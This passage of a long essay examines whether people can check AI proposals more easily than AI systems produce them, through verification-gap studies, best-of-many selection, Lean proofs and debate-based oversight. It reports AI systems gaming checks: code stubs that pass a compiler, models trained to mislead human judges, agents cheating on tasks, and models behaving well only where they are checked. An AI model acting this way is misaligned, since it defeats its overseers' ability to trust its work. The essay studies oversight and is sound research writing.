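Wentworth answered that "try again" won't help against a proposer that looks for cases the reviewer will wrongly find convincing. He also thinks everyday checking looks easy because people don't need to catch everything. He argued that almost nobody would feel competent to review a scientific paper if missing a mistake carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write one either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegating work to AI worthwhile.

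The two came closest to agreement on software security. Both accept that it is harder to verify that an arbitrary program is secure than to write a secure one. But Christiano pointed out that if someone correctly claims a program has a security hole, the claim is usually easy to verify, because they can demonstrate the attack. He expects AI systems to find the holes and people to check the findings, and methods such as debate build on a similar idea. He had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Fixing every reported problem doesn't prove that none remain, as another commenter noted, so people who can confirm what the AI finds still depend on how well it searched.

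### Can people judge alignment research?

The same disagreement matters a great deal for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike, then leading alignment work at OpenAI, argued in *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that researchers need not solve the whole problem themselves. They could build an AI system good enough to help find better alignment techniques, and check its work. The plan relies on academic research, including alignment research, being easier to evaluate than to produce, a claim Leike defends in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

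Christiano thinks checking a proposal is easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Physicists found it much easier to confirm that general relativity explains the evidence than to invent the theory. Customers can tell whether a computer chip is good by running programs on it.

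Christiano was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky holds that people could not safely check any AI output powerful enough to be decisive, such as a plan that would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. His examples are good evidence about ordinary research, but in many of them people can test the product and survive a failure. They may not be able to do that with a plan for controlling an AI system more capable than they are.

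Wentworth's objection applies to ordinary research too. He thinks expertise is largely knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to, so buyers without it can't judge what they are buying. A customer can see that a program runs, but may not think to ask whether other programmers can understand it or change it later. He adds that specifying exactly what a program should do is often about as hard as writing it.

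*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking is easy only once a specification exists, and that language models are weak at writing one. Flaws in the specification then affect every later judgment. The paper also acknowledges a contrary result, in which models were better at writing software tests than at recognising which tests were correct.

Christiano thought it plainly easier for people to recognise a good cipher than to design one. Another participant in the debate guessed in reply that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher. The two may have been counting different kinds of effort. Checking one more cipher now takes fairly little work because cryptographers have spent decades discovering what to check for. Alignment researchers have had much less time to do this.

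Christiano's general answer is that checking a proposal only needs to be easier than producing it. He wrote that what matters is "whether there are cases where verification is hard relative to generation". Another researcher who shares his view gave the example of a buyer who might miss a flaw in a refrigerator. That risk is a reason for the buyer to build one instead only if building a better one would be less work than noticing the flaw.

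This is a good argument for delegating, but a weaker one for the claim that the person who delegates stays in control. Suppose checking takes a hundredth of the effort of producing, and an AI system takes a week to write a plan that would take a human team 1,000 years. The team would still need ten years to check it. Christiano compares producing and checking by people of similar ability, while reviewers may face a proposer far faster or more capable than they are.

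Leike accepts part of this. He thinks people working alone would probably accept some bad alignment proposals, and he has more hope for people with AI assistance. He also thinks accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, because an AI system can always generate more proposals. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that selecting research that looks good to reviewers also rewards research that fools them.

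Part of the dispute is really about which research people have in mind. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divided research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a clear quantitative measure improved. Much of the work on making AI systems more capable is like this.
- In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, makes new testable predictions or follows from correct mathematics. Biology and physics belong here.
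- In conceptual research, they have neither experiments nor formal methods to rely on and must mostly just think about it. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are examples.

This division doesn't depend on how hard the work is to produce. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but physicists could test it.

Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is more worried about the conceptual part, because philosophers have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. He suggests automating experimental alignment research first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest.

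Carlsmith considers evaluating the AI system as well as its output. Researchers could study how a system behaves on tasks where they can check the answers, and use this to predict how it will behave where they can't. That would give a reviewer some reason to trust conceptual work they could not judge directly. But this method works badly if the system deliberately behaves well only on the checkable tasks, so researchers would first have to rule that out.

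Experience so far doesn't settle Yudkowsky's claim, which is about superhuman systems. Leike told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that alignment research is still "on easy mode" because current models "aren't really superhuman yet".

### Two measures of the gap

Researchers have tried to measure the difference between producing and checking in language models. Confusingly, they use the phrase "generation-verification gap" for at least two quantities:

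- **The gain from filtering.** Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much more accurate a model's answers become when it filters them itself. Suppose 60 of its 100 answers are right, and it keeps 50 answers, of which 40 are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, so the gap is 20 points.
- **The shortfall in selection.** Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measured how often a model produces a right answer that the checking method fails to pick out. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times and gets at least one right answer for 90 of them. If the method picks a right answer for only 70, the gap is 20 points.

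A better check increases the gain from filtering, which Song and colleagues call the gap, and reduces the shortfall in selection, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the gap. A large gap is therefore good in the first sense and bad in the second.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to reduce the shortfall with Weaver, a system they first described in 2025 that combines many unreliable checkers. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a weak model by current standards, answer each question 100 times. The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, science and general academic knowledge. Up to 33 other models then scored every answer, and Weaver chose one in three steps:

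1. It turns the scores into yes-or-no votes and drops the least useful checkers.
2. It estimates how accurate each remaining checker is, mostly from how often the checkers agree with one another. It needs the correct answers for only about 1% of the questions.
3. It gives more weight to the more accurate checkers and picks the answer most likely to be right.

The second step assumes that the checkers make their mistakes independently. If they do, two checkers that agree much more often than chance are probably both fairly accurate. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

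| How the answer is chosen | Questions right | Shortfall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 23.5 |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked checkers | 69.1% | 22.8 |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 19.7 |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 |
| Perfect check | 91.9% | 0 |

Averaging the scores of ten checkers was barely better than taking the first answer, so much of Weaver's advantage came from working out which checkers to trust. Running all the checkers takes a lot of compute, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate Weaver that kept about 98% of its performance with a tiny fraction of the compute. The 91.9% ceiling is probably too high, because three of the four sets are multiple choice. A model that answers 100 times will sometimes pick the right option by luck, and even a good checker may have no reason to prefer a lucky guess.

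### Puzzles, facts and proofs

How much checking helps depends heavily on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks, using a measure similar to the gain from filtering. Checking helped most on logic puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics, and less on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

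There is a shortcut for checking the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers, although Lu and colleagues also list this task as having none. A checker can multiply the original matrices and the proposed answer by the same random column of numbers and compare the results, which is much quicker than redoing the work. After several repeats, the checker is very unlikely to miss an error. The models presumably didn't use this method, and a reviewer who has never heard of it doesn't benefit from it either.

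Even a simple check takes some ability. Song and colleagues gave models four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. By filtering its answers, the largest Qwen-2 model raised its accuracy from about 9% to 26%, while the smaller ones gained essentially nothing. On trivia questions, all sizes gained less than one percentage point.

Song and colleagues also varied the model that produced the answers while keeping the checker the same. As the producer got stronger, checking improved the results less, because the remaining errors were harder to detect. These were 2024 models, but the result is worrying for human reviewers, whose abilities change slowly while AI systems improve.

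The choice of checker also matters. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by models from a different family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. One reason self-checking added little is that some newer models already check their work as they produce an answer. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs.

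For facts, whether checking helps depends on who supplies the candidate answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. It gave the correct score 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Some of this difference comes from the form of the question, since a guesser gets half of yes-or-no questions right but hardly any exact scores. Still, the model could recognise scores that it could not produce. This fits the small gains Song and colleagues found on trivia, because filtering a model's own answers helps only if one of them is right.

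Davidson and colleagues also trained smaller models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on a changed version of the fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct. If a person asked such a model to check an outdated claim, it could easily accept the claim by mistake.

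Written mathematical proofs are harder to check than puzzles. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models at writing and checking proofs. The strongest prover, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 64.5% on undergraduate problems and 48.9% on problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The checking test used 888 AI-written proofs that experts had already judged. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones, but the second figure fell to 55% when it also had to find the real error. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones.

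If GPT-5.5 checked its own doctoral-level proofs at those simple accept-or-reject rates, about 74% of the proofs it accepted would be valid, compared with 49% of all its proofs. The check would be useful, but about a quarter of the accepted proofs would still be wrong. These rates may be too pessimistic for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge. Stronger models have also come out since they did the work in July 2026.

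How well a model wrote proofs did little to predict how well it checked them. The correlation between its proving score and its overall checking score was only 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. Better provers were much better at rejecting invalid proofs (a correlation of 0.78), but some also rejected valid proofs over trivial omissions.

Two other papers suggest that solving and checking are partly separate skills. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems did not make it better at checking its solutions, although training it to check made it better at solving. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared how well small and leading models check competition proofs. The small models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to about 25% less consistent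 when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With better instructions, one small model matched a leading one. A weaker checker can therefore sometimes usefully judge a stronger system's proofs, at least in a field with clear standards.

### From cheap checks to expensive ones

Tasks can be sorted roughly by how much a check costs, starting with the cheapest:

| Kind of proposal | Example | What a check takes |
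|---|---|---|
| An answer with complete evidence | The factors of a number, or a proof in a form that a computer can check | A quick mechanical test |
| An improvement on a measure | A faster program | A trial run, if the measure is the right one |
| A fact | The score of a basketball game | A reliable record, or the same knowledge |
| A result in a mature field | A written proof, or a finding in biology | Expert time, and often a repeat of the experiment |
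| A claim that nothing is wrong | A program with no security holes | A search that may never be complete |
| Conceptual work | A philosophical argument, or a forecast of the distant future | Judgment, with no agreed test |

Most real proposals belong in several rows. A physician can quickly compare the dose of an acne cream with a guideline, but may need months to find out whether the cream works for the patient.

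A reviewer can sometimes make a proposal easier to check by restricting its form. For example, many websites let visitors use only simple formatting in their posts, rather than HTML, the code that web pages are written in. It is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless, and simple formatting is much easier to make safe.

Mathematicians can do something similar by asking for a proof that a computer can check. They accepted Alfred Kempe's written proof of the four colour theorem, about colouring maps, for eleven years before someone found the flaw. A computer would have rejected the flawed step immediately. People would still have to check that the theorem, as written in the computer's language, was the one they wanted to prove.

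## How a bad proposal can pass the check

A reviewer may accept a bad proposal because of a mistake in the check, as when a physician overlooks an allergy in a patient's record. But a bad proposal can also pass a check done without mistakes, if the criterion differs from what the reviewer wants. In the Bun project, the compiler correctly accepted Claude's stubs, but Sumner wanted code that worked. A more accurate check doesn't fix a wrong criterion, and it can make that problem worse by giving people more confidence in the result.

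### Repeated attempts

A *false acceptance* occurs when a check passes a proposal that the reviewer should have refused. Suppose a check catches 90% of flawed proposals. A single flawed proposal then has a 10% chance of passing. If an AI system submits 20, each with an unrelated flaw, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the check catches 99%, that chance is about 18% for 20 proposals and 87% for 200.

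Each time a reviewer sends work back, the new attempt is another chance for them to miss a flaw. Christiano's reply to a proposal he can't judge is "try again", which is safe only if he recognises every bad answer.

An answer that passes the check is most likely to be wrong on tasks that the AI system can rarely do. Suppose 1% of its attempts at a hard problem are right, and the check accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 right answers and 99 wrong ones would pass. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the accepted answer is wrong about 91% of the time. On an easy problem, where 90% of attempts are right, the same check accepts about one wrong answer for every 90 right ones.

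These figures hold only if the check's mistakes are independent. If the system resubmits the same flawed plan in different words, a check that caught it once will probably catch it again. But a check may also miss one kind of flaw every time, and a proposer that discovers this can keep exploiting it. Either way, it helps a reviewer to know how many attempts came before the current one.

Many automatic checks catch far fewer than 90% of failures. Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate a web browser or desktop as a person would, for example to book a table. Developers often use other AI systems to judge from screenshots whether an agent succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared two existing judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with their own Universal Verifier. They checked all three against human verdicts, which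 came from their own annotators for 140 runs and from outside annotators for 106.

| Judge and underlying model | Failed runs passed (140 / 106) | Successful runs rejected (140 / 106) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

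The existing judges accepted fewer failed runs when they used a newer model, partly because they became stricter with all runs. The Universal Verifier did better with the same model because of its design. It writes its criteria from the task alone, since a model that has already seen the agent's work tends to write criteria that fit that work. It then looks for the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and separately checks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an unwanted warranty. It still rejects nearly a third of successful runs, and repeated attempts would still get failures past it. At a false-acceptance rate of 8%, an agent that failed five times independently would have at least one failure accepted about 34% of the time. With the original WebVoyager judge, whose rate is 60%, this would happen 99% of the time.

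People miss failures too. When Rosset and colleagues showed the outside annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed about 17% of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. The verifier's reasoning often included something they had overlooked, though some annotators may have just deferred to it.

A measured error rate also applies only to proposals like those in the test. In 2024, WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 85% of 300 tasks, about as often as people agreed with each other. It agreed with people on 48% of the 106 runs. Stricter labelling may explain part of the drop, but the agents and tasks had also changed.

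### Choosing the best of many

People also use checks to choose among candidates. An AI system might write 100 plans, score each one and show the reviewer only the winner. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out how good the winner will be in a simple case:

1. Each candidate has a true quality *G* and a score *P* from the check. Both follow a normal distribution (jointly, in the technical sense), with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is *ρ*, which is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a useless one.
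2. It follows that *G* = *ρP* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *Z*, where *Z* is random noise that averages 0 and has nothing to do with the score.
3. The candidate with the highest score wins. Since the choice depends only on the scores, the winner's noise still averages 0.
4. The winner's expected quality is therefore *ρ* times the expected highest score. With a perfect check it would equal the expected highest score, so an imperfect check gives *ρ* times the gain of a perfect one.

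For a check with a correlation of 0.5, the expected results in standard deviations above the average candidate are:

| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

As the number of candidates grows, the highest-scoring candidate gets better, but its score also overstates its quality by more, so a reviewer who takes scores at face value will be increasingly disappointed. Making up for a poor check also takes many extra candidates. This check needs about 30 candidates to match what a perfect check gets from 4, and more than 2,500 to match what a perfect check gets from 16.

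The formula is exact only under these assumptions, and actual results can be worse. Reddy and Karmakar tested a crude check on programs in a tiny artificial language, where they could measure each program's true quality by running it. The quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell, reaching 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 2,048 candidates. Choosing by running the programs gave 0.83. In a richer language, the crude check's results levelled off instead of falling.

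In the formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality, but that stops being true if the check has a loophole. Searching through more candidates then mostly raises the chance of finding one that exploits the loophole. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 does this, scores higher than every candidate that doesn't, and is worthless. The chance that such a candidate wins is 1% among 10 candidates, 63% among 1,000, and over 99% among 5,000.

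A bad proposal can pass the check even if the AI system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Reddy and Karmakar had a model write up to 48 programs for each of a set of ordinary programming problems, and a weak AI judge scored the programs without running them. On 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, the judge gave a score of at least 0.8 to a program whose real result was 0.2 or less. When they instead told a model to write subtly wrong code, most of that code was correct.

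A stronger judge helps. On one set of problems, as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the quality of the weak judge's choices fell from 84% to 73% of the quality that a perfect check would have found. The stronger judge's fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could have been chance.

### Training against the check

Developers also use checks to change the AI system itself. During training, they reward outputs that pass, which makes similar outputs more common. The proposals then shift towards whatever the check wrongly accepts.

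Suppose an AI system can attempt a task in two ways. The honest way works half the time and passes the check only when it works, while a trick never works but always passes. At first, the system uses the trick once in 100 attempts. In each round, its developers retrain it to imitate the attempts that passed. The trick passes twice as often as the honest way, so the odds of the system using it double every round. The trick makes up 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten. By then, the pass rate has risen from about 50% to 96%, while the share of attempts that work has fallen from about 50% to 4%.

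That is worse than random error, which wastes some of the reviewer's effort but doesn't make the next proposal worse. It is also harder to notice, because the pass rate rises steadily. The example is pessimistic in one respect, because real training usually improves honest attempts too. If honest attempts nearly always passed, the trick would have almost no advantage. Tricks should therefore spread most on tasks the system can't yet do well, which are often hard for people to check.

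Researchers have known about this for years. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that when a model trains against a fixed automatic judge, called a reward model, the judge's scores keep rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Reddy and Karmakar reproduced the pattern in 2026 with a small model that learned to write Python programs over 400 training steps, and tried several ways of preventing it:

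- **Fixed check.** The reward came from a deliberately crude check of the code's surface features. Its scores rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The programs' real test results also rose to 0.62 at their peak, but then collapsed to 0.06 as the model settled on very short, useless answers.
- **Check corrected by real tests.** Every 25 steps, the researchers ran the tests on 10% of recent programs and used the results to correct the check. Real test results ended at 0.40.
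- **Check corrected by an AI judge.** An AI judge's opinions replaced the test results. The programs ended at 0.29.
- **Real tests throughout.** Running the tests on every program gave 0.46.

These are single runs of a small model with a weak check, so the exact numbers mean little. But the runs suggest that a modest amount of real testing can help a lot, provided someone uses the results to fix the check. The samples were less useful as a warning, because the errors Reddy and Karmakar found in each one did not correspond to how far the check had diverged from reality overall.

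A model can be trained to pass a human reviewer's check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on feedback about their answers and had people judge the results with limited time. After the training, people approved more answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers they approved rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, they had become more persuasive, for example by writing code that was harder to read.

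Those were early models, and developers have since worked hard on the problem, with very uneven results. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

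Reviewers need to know both the proposer's cheating rate and the check's false-acceptance rate. If GPT-6.2 Astra does 10,000 tasks and cheats at the rate Gray Swan measured, it cheats on 80 of them. A check that catches 90% of those lets 8 through. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same check lets 628 through. Both figures are probably too low if the 90% was measured on ordinary mistakes, because a cheating agent tends to produce work that looks successful.

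### What Lean guarantees

Computer-checked mathematics shows what can still go wrong when the check itself almost never errs. The most popular program for this among mathematicians is Lean. Someone writes a statement and its proof in Lean's precise language, and a small part of the program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof can use results from a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). If the kernel accepts the proof and nobody has added extra assumptions, the formal statement is a theorem.

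Until recently, translating a proof into this form took people years. Hales reports that a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI systems had written 13 million lines in 11 days. Nobody is going to read all of that, and nobody needs to in order to decide whether the theorem is true.

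The kernel is a program too, and it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did Nanoda, an independently written checker. The disproof was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but the disproof was checked with a week-old version that still had the bug. Lean's developers fixed theirs an hour after it was reported.

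Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that had passed the main kernel. He compares relying on one to towing a spare car that also doesn't work. De Moura replies that a second checker still makes an attack harder, because a false proof must then exploit a flaw in both programs. This seems right as long as people keep both up to date. The current version of Nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof.

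Lean's developers have since added a kernel, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent, so no programming mistake in it should let a contradiction through (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The official kernel checked the proof, so relying on con-leche still requires some trust in that older program. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

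### Whether the theorem is the right one

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Someone could write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" without realizing that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

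This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one that looks like Goldbach's conjecture, the famous unproved claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. His version requires only that subtracting the target from the sum of the two primes gives 0. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one also gives 0, so 3 and 3 satisfy the requirement for 20 (6 − 20 = 0) and for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because this weaker statement is true, although it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

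An expert would spot either problem in a short statement, but some statements need thousands of lines of definitions. Xena describes a formal proof by the AI company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the statement is right, according to the post, is that Axiom's system proved it. That is real evidence, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and impossible to prove, but the Goldbach example shows why it isn't conclusive.

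Sometimes the formal proof is of something other than the paper's main result. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who assumed that having Lean code meant the main theorem was verified would have supplied the wrong criterion themselves.

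The reviewer may also depend on the proposer for the computing power to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until he could run it, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The Yang–Mills review

The most prominent recent case of checking a statement concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written proof for the pure form of the theory, which leaves out matter. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, on the particles' masses, remained open.

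OpenAI gave the proof to an outside committee of five physicists and mathematicians led by David Gross, a Nobel laureate. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the company wanted outside teams to act as "shepherds" for this and two other results, which meant understanding and verifying each proof, explaining it, checking whether it credited earlier work, and deciding how to release it. Arthur Jaffe, a member of the Yang–Mills committee, had described the problem with Witten years earlier in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, so the committee knew what a solution was supposed to achieve.

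Since a computer could confirm that each step was valid, the committee concentrated on the definitions and the statement of the theorem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues' fourth report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), states that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

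The committee didn't devise the construction and couldn't have changed whether it worked, but they decided what it had to satisfy to be called Yang–Mills theory. This gave them much more influence than a yes-or-no verdict on OpenAI's own test would have. The research team in Sterne Kessler's example set no requirements of its own and ran the laboratory tests that the AI had specified. If the committee had likewise only applied OpenAI's test, they would have correctly verified a theorem that didn't support the announcement.

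The committee also decided when other people could see the proof, which was more controversial. In early November, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the committee planned to release the Lean version first and the 1,147 written pages later. On 25 November the committee released everything it still had, marking each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues defended a short delay because it let a proof be published together with an account of what it establishes, but they accepted that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. Secrecy also hindered the check, because other experts could have looked for problems during those weeks if they had seen the material.

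This kind of review also needs experts, who are scarce. Five leading experts spent weeks on one result, while OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers. Xena's author sees no reason to expect the Lean proofs in that release to fail, but notes that nobody has yet done the necessary checks on many of them.

### Solving and understanding

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a simpler case, because people had formulated it long before any AI system proved it. It implies that for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, quantum computers can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that a research system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model that is not public, found the proof on the third day of a run.

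Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it, and that it also has a Lean certificate. These experts decided less than the Yang–Mills committee did, because they had no new standard to set. They could confirm that the proof was right and that it proved the intended conjecture. They also came to understand why the conjecture is true, which they could not have learned from the certificate alone.

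Many mathematicians consider understanding a more important achievement than solving problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that solving problems is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians are after. If they are right, whether someone has proved a result is the wrong criterion for much of mathematics, even if Lean applies it accurately.

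How much this matters depends on what people want from a theorem. An engineer who relies on a proof that some software is secure may only need the theorem to be true, while a mathematician usually wants ideas that help with the next problem. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Mathematicians have always relied on some theorems they never checked, but in the past they could usually assume that somebody had understood the proof.

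Reading the written version of an AI's proof may not provide that understanding either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to certain equations of fluid motion can break down. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still be valid, but its validity doesn't show that the written argument is correct. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean can produce a proof that Lean accepts by changing the argument, and it will often have to if the written argument has a gap. A reader could therefore be rightly confident that the theorem is true and still learn a faulty explanation of why.

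Mathematicians also disagree about who should get credit for such proofs. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose contributions from AI. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Under the Leiden rule, a proof that no human devised raises much the same difficulty as an invention that no human conceived. Patent law would not treat the person who chose the problem, or the person who confirmed that the theorem was the right one, as the inventor.

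## How scalable oversight extends what people can check

Very few proposals will get as much expert attention as OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. Scalable oversight methods make up for this mostly by having AI systems do part of the checking. Researchers designed most of these methods for training, where the reviewer's verdict becomes the AI system's reward, but several could also help someone decide whether to accept a single proposal.

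Researchers compare these methods with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and a person questions it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most people who review an AI's answer are already in this position. It also summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which a single adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two who disagreed. When the adviser was human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

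### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the judge two AI systems with opposite interests. A debate has five steps:

1. Both systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most useful true information.
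5. The winner gets a reward at the loser's expense, so training makes both better at winning.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, and the judge prefers it because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters thought would decide the matter, not every argument about every destination. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska. Since Bob can beat any destination by naming a better one, Alice does best to open with the best one she knows.

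All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated that as a claim to test. It may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

After training, the system can answer without a debate, so the judge influences those answers only through earlier verdicts. This influence is weaker than Pettit's virtual control, which requires someone ready to step in.

### Why two advisers can settle harder questions than one

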